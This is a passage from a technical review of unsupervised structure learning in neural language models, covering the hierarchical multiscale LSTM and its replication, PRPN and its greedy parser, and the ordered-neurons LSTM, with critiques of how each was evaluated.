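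With the simpler output layer, the hierarchy gave an advantage of about 0.01 bits instead of 0.05. Chung and colleagues had also given their baseline LSTM the gated output layer. This probably handicapped the baseline, although the comparison looked fair because both networks had the same output layer. Part of the published advantage may therefore have come from the weaker baseline.

Kádár and colleagues also replaced the LSTM updates with the simplest kind of recurrence, to see whether the hierarchy alone could preserve information over long distances. The score worsened from 1.27 to 1.40 bpc. The first detector never fired and the second fired at every step, so the network did not segment the text at all. Chung and colleagues had conjectured that the loss of memory in a FLUSH keeps boundaries sparse. At least in this simpler design, that loss was not enough to do so, even though a FLUSH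 discards the layer's own previous state completely.

### Equal scores with different segments

The slope experiments most clearly show that segmentation can change without affecting prediction accuracy. Reducing the slope from the code's default of 0.5 ($a = 1$ in Chung and colleagues' notation) to 0.25 left the score at 1.27 bpc, but the ratio of first-layer to second-layer boundaries fell from 4.67 to 1.48.

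Comparing the segments with the length of a word shows how large this change is. *A Masked Segmental Language Model for Unsupervised Natural Language Segmentation* (2021) gives an average of 4.44 characters per word for Penn Treebank. This figure evidently excludes spaces, because the study's task was to recover the words. With one space added, an average word takes 5.44 characters.

| Slope | Average first-layer segment | Average second-layer segment | Words per second-layer segment |
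|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 characters | 11.1 characters | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.2 characters | 4.8 characters | 0.9 |

The second layer's segments averaged two words in length at one slope and less than one word at the other, but the two networks predicted the next character equally well.

The slope affects only the training signal, so both settings allow the same networks, but training produced different ones. If accurate prediction required one particular segmentation, networks with equal scores should have segmented the text similarly. The result suggests that the prediction objective only loosely constrains the segmentation, so a good bpc score is not evidence that a network has found words or phrases.

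Training failed with a slope of 1.0. The model scored 4.32 bpc, and both detectors fired at every step. This agrees with Chung and colleagues' warning about starting with a steep slope, but it does not test their annealing schedule, which increases the slope gradually.

### How many boundaries could be word ends

The boundary frequencies also limit how well the first layer could have matched words. One word end per 5.44 characters means that 18.4 per cent of characters are word ends. In the base version, the detector fired at 42 per cent of characters. Even if it found every word end and marked each one once, its precision could be no higher than

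$$P_{\max} = \frac{1/5.44}{0.42} = \frac{0.184}{0.42} \approx 0.44$$

At least 56 per cent of the boundaries were therefore not word ends. Even with perfect recall, F1 would be at most 61 per cent. Boundaries placed at random with the same frequency would have a precision of 18 per cent and an F1 of about 26 per cent. The network's actual F1 cannot be calculated from the frequencies alone, and it could be lower than the random score.

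The ceiling depends on the scoring convention. A lenient scorer might accept two boundaries per word, one at the space and one just after it, which would raise the ceiling to 88 per cent. But each pair would enclose a one-character segment, which is hardly a linguistic unit.

Some of the extra boundaries might mark morphemes, but morphemes probably cannot explain most of them. The detector fired about 2.3 times per word, so it placed at least 1.3 boundaries per word somewhere other than the word's end. Many of the most common English words, such as *the*, *of* and *in*, have only one morpheme.

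Among the networks in the ablation table, the ceiling tends to fall as prediction improves. It is 80 per cent for the version without layer normalisation or a schedule, which had the worst score, and 29 per cent for the version with the simpler output layer, which had the best. The version with a slope of 0.25 has a ceiling of 59 per cent. If good prediction came from finding words, the ceiling would be more likely to rise as prediction improved. However, eight networks are too few to establish a trend, and a high ceiling does not mean the boundaries were in the right places.

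In the newspaper passage that Chung and colleagues showed in a figure, the original network's first detector fired between 47 and 56 times in 270 characters, or at 17 to 21 per cent of them. The base version in the replication fired about twice as often. A passage of that length would contain about 50 word ends, so the original network's counts are compatible with an almost perfect match to words.

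More boundaries also mean more computing steps. The original network took about 59 per cent fewer steps on its passage than an ordinary three-layer LSTM. At the boundary frequencies found in the replication, the base version would take 47 to 50 per cent fewer steps, and the best-scoring version only 25 to 35 per cent fewer.

### Limits of the replication

Kádár and colleagues did not report boundary precision, recall or F1 either. They compared their pictures of segmented text with the published ones and used boundary frequencies as a summary. They argue that segment quality does not correlate with prediction performance, but they did not measure quality against words or phrases. The ratio of boundary frequencies cannot replace that measurement, since the designer of a network with a fixed clock can choose any ratio. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that networks can predict equally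 well while segmenting the text very differently.

The replication reports one score and one pair of frequencies per version, but not how much they vary between training runs. The difference of 0.01 bits between the best hierarchical network and the best LSTM could be chance, and so could the change in segmentation that followed the change in slope. If the segmentation changed by chance, the slope was not the cause. That would still not support the linguistic interpretation, because boundaries that change substantially from one run to the next would be just as hard to treat as a discovery about English.

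The failure on Text8 is harder to interpret. The shared code was tuned for Penn Treebank, and Kádár and colleagues used the same initialisation and weight penalty for both corpora because the original paper did not specify them. They call their use of the learning-rate schedule an informed guess, and it may also have suited Text8 badly. They checked for improvement after every epoch, which takes about 7,000 updates on Text8 but fewer than 900 on Penn Treebank, so the model trained for at least seven times as many updates on Text8 before the learning rate could first be cut. Their result shows that the published description and the shared code were not enough to reproduce the original score, but it does not show that the score was wrong.

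Penn Treebank is a rather artificial text for the ablations. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) calls it "fundamentally flawed" for character-level work, because the standard version has no punctuation, capital letters or numbers and uses only 10,000 different words. A network can learn which letters may follow one another within that closed list, whereas the next letter in ordinary text is harder to predict. This probably affects where a detector sensitive to surprise would fire, so the boundary frequencies may be different on other texts. A small, closed vocabulary should, if anything, make whole words easier to learn as units.

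### Later uses in studies of language processing

Researchers have since used the hierarchical network to study how the brain processes speech, the kind of application Kádár and colleagues had in mind. These studies treat its layers as representations at different timescales, and one also treats them as specific linguistic units.

Schmitt, Erb and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting speech from a cortical hierarchy of event-based time scales*, compared a five-layer hierarchical network with an ordinary five-layer LSTM. The hierarchical network was the replication's simplified version, without top-down connections. Both networks read words instead of characters and were trained to predict the next word on more than 130 million words of German text, with nearly all punctuation removed. Thirty-four people listened to a story about an hour long while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For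 every word in the story, the researchers computed the surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave the word) from one layer at a time.

In the hierarchical network, surprisal from higher layers matched brain activity further from the temporal lobe and closer to the parietal lobe. The shift was about 12 millimetres per layer in the left hemisphere. The layers of the ordinary LSTM showed no such order. In a separate test on scrambled text, the higher layers of the hierarchical network gained more from long stretches of intact context than its lower layers did. The LSTM again showed no such pattern.

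The comparison was well controlled, since the networks had almost the same number of parameters, about 31.4 million, and predicted the next word with similar accuracy, 12 per cent for the hierarchical network and 13 per cent for the LSTM. It is therefore good evidence that the design separates timescales when the input consists of words, but not that the layers correspond to phrases or sentences. Schmitt and colleagues caution that the network's segments need not coincide with the events that people would mark in the story, and that information leaks from one segment to the next. The hierarchical network also did not explain brain activity better overall. The LSTM did significantly better in two regions, including the early auditory cortex, and the hierarchical network's advantages elsewhere were not significant.

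*Multi-talker speech comprehension at different temporal scales* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger assumption about the layers. It assigns the four layers of a hierarchical network to phonemes, syllables, words and phrases, and uses the last unit of the fourth layer for the sentence. The network took Mandarin phonemes as input and learned to judge whether one sentence followed another. It was correct for 83 per cent of the sentence pairs in the experiment. The researchers related its activity to electrical recordings (EEG) from 33 people with normal hearing and 41 with hearing loss at very high frequencies, who listened to one speaker or to two at once. They concluded that when two people spoke, the listeners with hearing loss had trouble with phonemes, syllables and sentences, but not with words or phrases. This conclusion depends on each layer representing the unit assigned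 to it.

Li and colleagues checked the labels in two ways. First, they found only weak correlations between the activity at the five levels, all below 0.22, which shows that the levels differ but not that any of them represents words or phrases. Second, they gave the network 20 four-syllable sentences in which every syllable has the same vowel, such as *mā ma mà mǎ* ("mother scolds horse"). They expected activity for these sentences to be more similar in the phoneme and syllable layers than in the higher ones, and report that it was. But they also describe the activity in their plot as more dispersed in those two layers and more centralised in the higher ones, which is hard to reconcile with greater similarity in the lower layers. At best, this test separates the lower layers from the higher ones, but it cannot distinguish a word layer from a phrase layer.

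Li and colleagues could have checked directly whether the detectors' boundaries match linguistic ones. For a separate analysis, a native speaker had marked the word boundaries, and a parser had marked the phrase boundaries, which a native speaker then corrected. Comparing these with the detectors' output would have given boundary precision and recall for each layer. Instead, Li and colleagues do not cite the replication and cite Schmitt and colleagues' results as a sign that the model captures different linguistic levels, although that study did not compare its model's layers with linguistic units.

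In the peer reviews published with the article by Li and colleagues, one reviewer who had read the analysis code reported that the predictors for each level combined the network's activity with plain markers of where the phonemes, syllables, words, phrases or sentences occurred. A separate analysis that used only such markers had given similar results. If the reviewer read the code correctly, the markers alone may explain the main EEG findings. In an earlier reply about that separate analysis, Li and colleagues argued that the two kinds of predictor complement each other, because the markers encode only timing while the network's activity encodes content. The reviewer asked for an analysis that separates the two. Another reviewer noted that the study tested only one network, so it lacks the comparison with an ordinary LSTM that Schmitt and colleagues had made.

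## The Parsing-Reading-Predict Network and its greedy parser

The hierarchical multiscale LSTM has a fixed number of levels, so its segments cannot form a syntax tree of arbitrary depth. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced a language model from which full trees can be built, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN). At each word, the PRPN computes a number called the syntactic distance. These distances limit how far back the recurrent part of the model can look. After training, a simple greedy parser turns them into a binary tree. Shen and colleagues later used the same parser with the ordered-neurons LSTM, replacing syntactic distance with forget depth.

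### Syntactic distance

*An Imitation Learning Approach to Unsupervised Parsing* (2019) defines the syntactic distance at a word as the height of the lowest node in the tree that covers both that word and the one before it. In the example sentence, the distance at *payrolls* is 1, the height of the noun phrase that contains *factory* and *payrolls*. The distance at *fell* is 3, the height of the whole sentence, because no smaller phrase contains both *payrolls* and *fell*.

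| | factory | payrolls | fell | in | September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height in the linguists' tree | – | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Invented network output | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The tree depends only on the order of the distances, so a network does not need to produce the heights themselves. In *Straight to the Tree*, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018) trained a parser on hand-made trees to predict such distances, and it performed about as well as other supervised parsers on Penn Treebank. Distances can therefore represent syntax trees well, but PRPN must learn them from next-word prediction alone, which is harder.

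The first of its three parts, the parsing network, is a small convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position. It takes the vectors $e$ of the current word and the $L$ words before it:

$$u_i = \text{ReLU}(W_c\,[e_{i-L}; \dots; e_i] + b_c), \qquad d_i = \text{ReLU}(W_d\,u_i + b_d)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. In the word-level language model, $L$ was 5. Later words do not affect $d_i$, so the distances in "They cut payrolls in September" and "They cut payrolls in factories" are identical up to and including *in*, even though *in September* belongs with the verb and *in factories* with the noun.

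### The gates

The second part, the reading network, stores a state for every word and looks back over the stored states at each step. At word $t$, a gate $g_i^t$ controls access to the state of an earlier word $i$:

$$\alpha_j^t = \frac{\text{hardtanh}\big(\tau\,(d_t - d_j)\big) + 1}{2}, \qquad g_i^t = \prod_{j=i+1}^{t-1} \alpha_j^t$$

The function hardtanh limits values to the range from $-1$ to 1. The constant $\tau$ was 10, so $\alpha_j^t$ is 1 if $d_t$ exceeds $d_j$ by at least 0.1 and 0 if it falls short by at least 0.1. A single $\alpha_j^t$ of 0 makes the product zero for every word before position $j$, which hides those words. The word just before $t$ is always visible, because its product has no factors and equals 1.

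With the invented distances, *fell* has access to both *factory* and *payrolls*. At *in*, the distance of 0.9 at *fell* blocks access to the earlier words, leaving only *fell*. At *September*, only *in* is accessible. The blocked words still contribute indirectly, since the state stored at *fell* already draws on *factory payrolls*. These limits follow the model's assumption that a word depends directly only on its parent in the tree and its siblings to the left.

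The reading network weights the stored states by their similarity to the current input, multiplies the weights by the gates and feeds the weighted sum into an ordinary LSTM update. Shen and colleagues call the gated weights a probability distribution, but their formula divides them by the sum of the gates, so they may not add up to 1. For example, they add up to 1/3 when there are three stored words and all are fully visible.

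The third part, the predict network, uses the same kind of gated attention to predict the next word. Because that word is not yet available, the network uses the preceding words to estimate the next distance.

The gates can take any value between 0 and 1, so the prediction error can train the parsing network without the straight-through estimator that the boundary detectors need. But once two distances differ by more than 0.1, hardtanh is flat and their comparison contributes no gradient.

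Soft gates can also produce ranges that partly overlap, which is impossible in a tree. To obtain valid trees after training, Shen and colleagues let $\tau$ go to infinity, which makes every gate 0 or 1, and prove that ranges then cannot partly overlap. Suppose the range of word $v$ starts at $u$, and the range of a later word $n$ starts at $m$, between $u$ and $v$. Since $m$ lies inside the range of $v$, $d_m < d_v$. Since $v$ lies inside the range of $n$, $d_v < d_n$. Together these give $d_m < d_n$, but the range of $n$ can start at $m$ only if $d_m > d_n$, which is a contradiction. The proof holds for any distances, including random ones, so nested ranges alone are not evidence that the model has learned linguistic structure.

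### Prediction scores

On the words of Penn Treebank, PRPN reached a perplexity of 61.98, against 65.81 for Shen and colleagues' two-layer LSTM baseline. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per word, and lower is better. With ordinary attention in place of gated attention, PRPN scored 64.42, so the distances account for 2.44 of the 3.83 points gained. Some of that gain might come from hiding distant words, whether or not the distances set the range. Shen and colleagues did not test a version with a fixed range, which would have separated the two explanations. A well-tuned four-layer LSTM from another group did better than all three, at 58.3.

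A character-level version scored 1.202 bits per character on Penn Treebank, compared with 1.24 for the hierarchical multiscale LSTM. In the three test passages that Shen and colleagues show, the distance tended to be higher between the last letter of a word and the space. They call this "strong proof that the model can understand the latent structure of data", but it is much weaker evidence than that because the input included the spaces, as it did for the boundary detectors.

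### The steps of the greedy parser

The greedy parser takes a sentence with one score per word and works from the top down:

1. Find the word with the highest score.
2. Group everything to the left of that word.
3. Group everything to the right of that word, and join the word to this group.
4. Repeat the procedure inside each group until only single words remain.

In the example, the highest score is 0.9, at *fell*. The parser groups *factory payrolls* on the left and *in September* on the right, and joins *fell* to the right-hand group. Both groups have only two words, so nothing remains to be decided:

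[ [factory payrolls] [fell [in September]] ]

This is the linguists' tree, and to find it the parser only needed *fell* to have the highest score. The other four scores could have been in any order.

If the score of *payrolls* were 1.0 instead of 0.1, the first split would separate *factory* from the rest, and *payrolls* would join the group *fell in September*. Inside that group *fell* has the highest score. Nothing lies to its left, so the parser simply joins it to *in September*:

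[ factory [payrolls [fell [in September]]] ]

One wrong score has produced the right-branching tree, with an F1 of 66.7.

Some accounts of the parser leave out step 3. *The Limitations of Limited Context for Constituency Parsing* (2021), for example, describes a procedure that cuts the sentence in two before the highest-scoring word and then applies the scores again inside both parts. The results differ if *September* scores higher than *in*. The two-way procedure would then produce *[fell in] September*, while the parser of Shen and colleagues would still return *fell [in September]*, because it has already joined *fell* to everything after it. *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing* (Dyer, Melis and Blunsom, 2019) points out that the parser of Shen and colleagues cannot produce every possible tree and leans towards right-branching ones.

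With this parser, PRPN scored an F1 of 70.0 on WSJ10. Shen and colleagues compared this with 61.7 for right-branching trees, a figure from Klein and Manning's work, and 71.9 for Klein and Manning's constituent-context model, which takes part-of-speech tags rather than words as input. The ordered-neurons paper later reported 56.6 for right-branching trees on the same sentences, presumably because the scoring differed.

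### The 2018 replication

Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018), in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*, tried to reproduce the parsing result with the published code. They found several problems in the original experiments:

- The prediction scores and the parsing scores came from two different networks. PRPN-LM, the configuration for language modelling, had word vectors four times as large and layers three times as large as PRPN-UP, the one for unsupervised parsing. No single network had been shown to do both tasks well.
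- PRPN-UP had trained on the sentences on which it was later tested, although without their trees. Earlier work on grammar induction had done the same.
- Parse quality on what was effectively the test set had guided the tuning, so the hand-made trees had influenced a supposedly unsupervised result.

They also had reasons to doubt that the model could parse reliably. It computes each distance without seeing the words to the right, and other research had found that recurrent language models miss some syntactic dependencies.

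Htut and colleagues trained both configurations on *Wall Street Journal* text, with separate training, validation and test sections. They also trained both on AllNLI, a collection of 280,500 different sentences from two datasets built for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each network five times, from different random starts. For the results below, they decided when to stop training by prediction quality, without using any trees.

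| Configuration | Training text | WSJ10, mean F1 | WSJ test set, mean F1 | WSJ test set, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRPN-LM | WSJ | 70.5 | 37.4 | 38.1 |
| PRPN-UP | WSJ | 62.2 | 26.0 | 32.8 |
| PRPN-LM | AllNLI | 52.4 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| PRPN-UP | AllNLI | 66.3 | 38.3 | 39.8 |

The problems in the original design did little to inflate the scores. When PRPN-UP trained on all the WSJ sentences, including the test sentences, it averaged 26.4 on the test set, compared with 26.2 with a proper split. On WSJ10 it averaged 64.7 and its best run scored 70.9, so the published 70.0 is closer to its best run than to its average. Using the hand-made trees to decide when to stop training lowered PRPN-LM's test score from 37.4 to 33.4. Training stopped after about 13 passes through the text instead of 65.

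PRPN-LM parsed WSJ sentences better than PRPN-UP when both were trained on WSJ text, even though PRPN-UP was the version tuned for parsing. A single network could therefore predict well and produce reasonable trees. Only the best run of the AllNLI-trained PRPN-LM supports Htut and colleagues' description of it as the best parser on the full test set. Its five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5.4, and their mean score was lower than that of PRPN-LM trained on WSJ.

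### Two baselines for the same score

Whether 37.4 is a good score depends on which right-branching baseline it is compared with. Htut and colleagues list right-branching trees at 16.5 on the WSJ test set, less than half of PRPN's score. The ordered-neurons paper by Shen and colleagues reprints the 37.4 but lists right-branching trees at 39.8, slightly above PRPN.

Punctuation probably explains most of the difference between the baselines. *Unsupervised Latent Tree Induction with Deep Inside-Outside Recursive Autoencoders* (2019), which introduced a parser called DIORA, kept punctuation, converted the linguists' trees to binary ones, and also gives 16.5. A final full stop greatly lowers the score for right-branching. If the example sentence ends with a full stop, every group in the right-branching tree contains it, but *factory payrolls*, *fell in September* and *in September* do not. The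 tree then shares no phrase with the linguists' analysis, and its F1 drops from 66.7 to zero.

Htut and colleagues do not specify how they treated punctuation in the full test set. The WSJ-trained network probably never saw any, since Kim and colleagues, in their study of compound grammars, note that Shen's group discarded it for training, so 39.8 is the more suitable baseline. But in the DIORA study, the WSJ-trained PRPN scores at best 52.4 on sentences of up to 40 words without punctuation, where right-branching trees score 40.7. PRPN's best run on the full test set scores 38.1. The few sentences longer than 40 words can hardly account for that drop, so the two scores were probably calculated in different ways. The figure of 37.4 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether PRPN beats right-branching trees on long sentences.

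The low baseline is still in use, although the confusion has been resolved. *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) compares DIORA's score of 55.7 with a right-branching baseline of 16.5.

### Why the replication counted as a success

Htut and colleagues called PRPN "the first clear success for latent tree learning with neural networks". In latent tree learning, a network learns to choose a tree for each sentence while training on another task. Two earlier latent tree models, RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but their trees did not resemble those a linguist would draw. Their mean scores on WSJ were between 13.1 and 22.8, while random trees scored 21.3.

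Even 37.4 is a large improvement over those models. The best WSJ-trained PRPN-LM also recovered 63.9 per cent of the noun phrases, compared with 22.3 per cent for random trees. The claim that PRPN succeeded rests on its beating chance and the earlier networks, and it still holds with the higher baseline. But these results do not establish that PRPN parses English better than always branching to the right.

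### Kim's retraining in 2019

In *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars*, Kim, Rush and colleagues (2019) retrained PRPN on English and Chinese and scored it alongside right-branching trees under the same conditions. They kept punctuation in the training text but ignored it when scoring.

| | English F1 | Chinese F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PRPN, default settings | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| PRPN, tuned | 41.2 | 36.1 |
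| Right-branching trees | 34.8 | 20.6 |
| Random trees | 17.0 | 17.4 |

On English, PRPN beat right-branching trees only after tuning of settings such as its size, learning rate and initial weights. On Chinese, it beat them by a wide margin even with the default settings. Right-branching trees do little better than chance on Chinese, so the Chinese result is the stronger evidence that PRPN learned something from the text.

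The kinds of phrases it found also support this. The tuned English network recovered 63.9 per cent of noun phrases but only 27.3 per cent of verb phrases. A right-branching tree does roughly the reverse, because it finds verb phrases that run to the end of the sentence and misses nearly every noun phrase that ends earlier. Kim and colleagues' own model had almost the same English F1, 40.7, but recovered 76.6 per cent of verb phrases and 39.5 per cent of noun phrases. Its trees had an F1 of 68.3 when scored against right-branching trees, so models with similar overall scores can produce very different trees.

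The retraining gives less support to the idea that the trees help prediction. Tuned PRPN had a perplexity of 96.7 on English, slightly worse than an ordinary recurrent language model's 93.2. On a million sentences from a larger corpus, the two were practically equal, at 77.7 and 77.4.

In their study of compound grammars, Kim and colleagues trained PRPN without punctuation and chose its settings by F1 on validation trees. Over four runs, it averaged an F1 of 47.3 on the WSJ test set, compared with 39.5 for right-branching trees. That gain is about a sixth of the gap between right-branching trees and the best possible binary trees. PRPN was not just copying right-branching trees, since its trees had an F1 of only 39.9 against them. Trees from different runs had an F1 of 82.3 against one another. On Chinese, PRPN averaged 30.4, about ten points above right-branching. These scores are not fully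 unsupervised, because choosing the settings by F1 requires hand-made trees.

Later methods scored considerably higher on English. *Self-Training for Unsupervised Parsing with PRPN* (2020) trained the network on its own parses, which improved its parsing mostly on longer sentences. *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests* (2020) used a different approach and reached a mean F1 of 62.8 on the WSJ test set, about 15 points above PRPN's best run.

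## The ordered-neurons LSTM

The PRPN computes its distances in a separate parsing network. Shen and colleagues considered this unwieldy, and in 2018 they built the hierarchy into the memory cells of an LSTM instead. Their ordered-neurons LSTM ranks the cells and erases them from the lowest rank upwards. The greedy parser then uses the number of cells erased at each word, called the forget depth, in place of the PRPN's distance.

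### Memory for unfinished constituents

At most words in a sentence, several constituents are unfinished at once. In "Factory payrolls fell in September", for example, the sentence, the verb phrase and the prepositional phrase are all unfinished at the word *in*. Shen and colleagues wanted the network's state to hold information about every unfinished constituent. Because the number of these constituents changes from word to word while the number of cells is fixed, the network has to reallocate its cells at each step.

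When a constituent ends, so do all the smaller ones inside it. If large constituents are stored in high-ranking cells and small ones in low-ranking cells, the network can clear everything that has ended by erasing every cell below some rank. An ideal network might have four groups of cells, from highest to lowest rank: one for the sentence, one for a noun phrase or verb phrase, one for a prepositional phrase, and one for a single word.

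| Word | Constituents that continue from the previous word | Groups erased |
|---|---|---|
| payrolls | sentence, noun phrase | 2 |
| fell | sentence | 3 |
| in | sentence, verb phrase | 2 |
| September | sentence, verb phrase, prepositional phrase | 1 |

The noun phrase ends at *payrolls*, but the network clears its cells one step later, at *fell*.

The training objective does not require the network to use its cells this way. Zhang (2020) gives the reasoning behind the design in *Latent Tree Learning with Ordered Neurons*: a constituent spans more words than the smaller ones inside it, so information about it stays useful for prediction longer, and training should store that information in cells that are rarely erased. This is plausible, but information can stay useful for a long time without belonging to a constituent. The topic of an article, for example, helps to predict words long after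 the sentence that introduced it has ended.

### Cumax

The ranking depends on a function called cumax, the cumulative sum of a softmax. A softmax turns any vector $z$ into positive numbers that add up to 1, and cumax adds these numbers up from the first entry onwards:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{cumax}(z)_k = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_k$$

To see why this produces an ordered gate, take a binary gate $g = (0, \dots, 0, 1, \dots, 1)$, where 0 erases a cell and 1 keeps it. The gate has a single split point, the position $d$ of the first 1. Let $p_k$ be the probability that $d = k$. The gate keeps cell $k$ if the first 1 comes at or before position $k$. Since $d$ has only one value, the probabilities of the possible positions add up:

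$$P(g_k = 1) = P(d \le k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i = \text{cumax}(z)_k$$

The expected value of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so cumax gives the expected value of the binary gate.

With three cells and softmax values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the possibilities are:

| Position of the first 1 | Probability | Gate | Cells erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | (1, 1, 1) | 0 |
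| 2 | 0.2 | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

The average of the three gates, weighted by their probabilities, is (0.1, 0.3, 1.0). The expected number of erased cells is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 2 = 1.6$.

The network uses the average gate instead of picking a split point. Cumax is smooth, so training can use its true gradient and does not need the straight-through estimator.

Low-ranking cells come first in the vector and high-ranking cells last, so long-lasting information belongs at the end, where the gate is closest to 1. The abstract can mislead here because it says that updating a cell also updates those that "follow it in the ordering", but in the equations these cells come before it in the vector.

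### The master gates and the cell update

The ordered-neurons LSTM keeps the usual gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ and the candidate $\hat{c}_t$, and adds two master gates:

$$\tilde{f}_t = \text{cumax}(u_t), \qquad \tilde{i}_t = 1 - \text{cumax}(v_t)$$

The network computes $u_t$ and $v_t$ from the current input and its own previous output, as it does for the ordinary gates, but with separate weights.

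The master forget gate $\tilde{f}_t$ controls erasing, and its values rise towards 1 along the vector. The master input gate $\tilde{i}_t$ controls writing, and its values fall towards 0. The master input gate must stay high far along the vector for a word whose information should last, but only over the first few cells for a word that matters only locally.

The product of the two gates, $\omega_t$, measures their overlap, and the ordinary gates act only there:

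$$\omega_t = \tilde{f}_t \circ \tilde{i}_t$$
$$\hat{f}_t = f_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde{f}_t - \omega_t)$$
$$\hat{i}_t = i_t \circ \omega_t + (\tilde{i}_t - \omega_t)$$
$$c_t = \hat{i}_t \circ \hat{c}_t + \hat{f}_t \circ c_{t-1}$$

If the master gates were binary, each cell would be in one of four situations, three of which closely resemble the operations of the hierarchical multiscale LSTM.

| Master forget gate | Master input gate | New content of the cell | Multiscale operation |
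|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Old content, unchanged | COPY |
| 1 | 1 | Ordinary LSTM update | UPDATE |
| 0 | 1 | Candidate only | FLUSH (nearly) |
| 0 | 0 | Zero | None |

Shen and colleagues interpret the overlap as the memory of constituents that began before the current word and include it. This memory must take in new information without losing the old, which an ordinary LSTM update allows.

In practice the gates take intermediate values. Suppose the master forget gate is (0.1, 0.3, 1.0), the master input gate is (0.8, 0.3, 0), and all ordinary gates are 0.5. The overlap is (0.08, 0.09, 0), which gives:

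| Cell | Share of old content kept | Share of candidate added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

The update almost entirely rewrites the first cell, but it can never change the third, which ranks highest. The last entry of cumax is always 1, so the third cell's master forget gate is always 1 and its master input gate is always 0. The cell therefore keeps its starting value.

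Master gates with one entry per cell would increase the number of gate weights by about half, so Shen and colleagues let neighbouring cells share entries. A layer with $D$ cells and a chunk size of $C$ has master gates with $D_m = D/C$ entries, each of which applies to $C$ cells. In the main experiment $D$ was 1,150 and $C$ was 10, which gave 115 entries. The ten cells in the highest chunk can't store anything, but they make up less than 1 per cent of the layer. Cells within a chunk have no order, although their ordinary gates can still take different values.

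### How strictly the order holds

The master gates always follow the ranking, but the complete update may not. Where the two master gates overlap, the ordinary forget gate can erase a cell and keep a lower-ranking one, so the ordering is a bias that training can override. If the master forget gate were 1 everywhere and the master input gate were 1 everywhere except in the highest chunk, the network would be an ordinary LSTM apart from that chunk. Forget depth would then be zero at every word, however much the ordinary gates erased.

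Erased information can also return, because the candidate and all the gates still depend on the previous output $h_{t-1}$. Information from a cleared cell can therefore enter the new content of any cell that can be written to. The same can happen in the multiscale network after a FLUSH. Retaining this information may be useful, because the plural form of *payrolls* can matter for the verb even after the noun phrase has ended.

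The design also gives the cells different timescales before training starts. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that standard starting weights put most forget gates near 0.5, and that a cell with a constant forget gate of $f$ retains information for roughly $1/(1-f)$ steps, which is two steps at 0.5 and 100 steps at 0.99. If the inputs to cumax start close to zero, its softmax values are nearly equal and its output rises in nearly even steps, from 1/115 to 1 in the main experiment, so some cells are fast and others slow. Because these different timescales exist before the model has processed any text, they are not evidence about English, but changes in forget depth from word to word could be.

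### From forget depth to a tree

To parse a sentence, Shen and colleagues set the trained network's state to zero, feed in the words and compute the forget depth at each one. As in the PRPN, later words do not affect the score. Shen and colleagues give two expressions for forget depth and treat them as equal:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_t] = \sum_{k=1}^{D_m} k\, p_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_m - \sum_{k=1}^{D_m} \tilde{f}_{t,k}$$

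For softmax values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the first expression gives $0.1 + 0.4 + 2.1 = 2.6$ and the second gives $3 - 1.4 = 1.6$. The first is the expected position of the first 1, and the second is the expected number of zeros before it, so they always differ by one. This does not affect the trees, because the parser uses only the order of the scores. *Syntactic Inductive Biases for Deep Learning Methods* (Shen, 2022) describes the score as the amount of low-level information erased, which fits the second expression.

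The greedy parser first splits the sentence before the word with the greatest forget depth. In the ideal network described above, the depths at *payrolls*, *fell*, *in* and *September* are 2, 3, 2 and 1, so the parser first splits before *fell* and recovers the linguists' tree. The tie between *payrolls* and *in* makes no difference because the first split separates them.

The depth at the first word can also affect the tree, even though the state is zero, so there is nothing to erase. If *factory* had the highest score and the other scores were unchanged, the parser would separate it from the rest of the sentence and return the right-branching tree.

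Because forget depth is an average, different gate values can produce the same depth. A split point that is certain to be at position 2 of 3 gives a depth of 1, and so does one that is equally likely to be at position 1 or 3. The gates are (0, 1, 1) in the first case and (0.5, 0.5, 1) in the second, so the network treats its memory quite differently, but the parser receives the same score.

### Prediction scores

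Shen and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the words of the Penn Treebank. They closely followed the settings of AWD-LSTM, a strong three-layer LSTM from 2017, but tuned some of the dropout rates by hand. These rates control how much of the network is randomly switched off during training.

| Network | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| PRPN | – | 62.0 |
| AWD-LSTM | 24 million | 57.3 |
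| Ordered-neurons LSTM | 25 million | 56.17 |
| Two-layer LSTM of Dyer and colleagues | 24 million | 54.6 |
| AWD-LSTM with a different output layer | 22 million | 54.4 |

The drop in perplexity from 57.3 to 56.17 is equivalent to about 0.03 bits per word. It is larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.12 in perplexity. Zhang retrained the network five times with the published settings and got a similar perplexity of 56.33. But the ordered network also had a million extra parameters and its own dropout rates, so the ordering may not account for the whole gain.

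Gu and colleagues separate two changes to the architecture. The cumax function imposes the order, and the master gates add a second set of gates to the ordinary ones. A second set of gates could help even without an order, so comparing the complete design with an ordinary LSTM does not distinguish the two effects. Gu and colleagues also consider the design's speed and the way its gates scale to be drawbacks.

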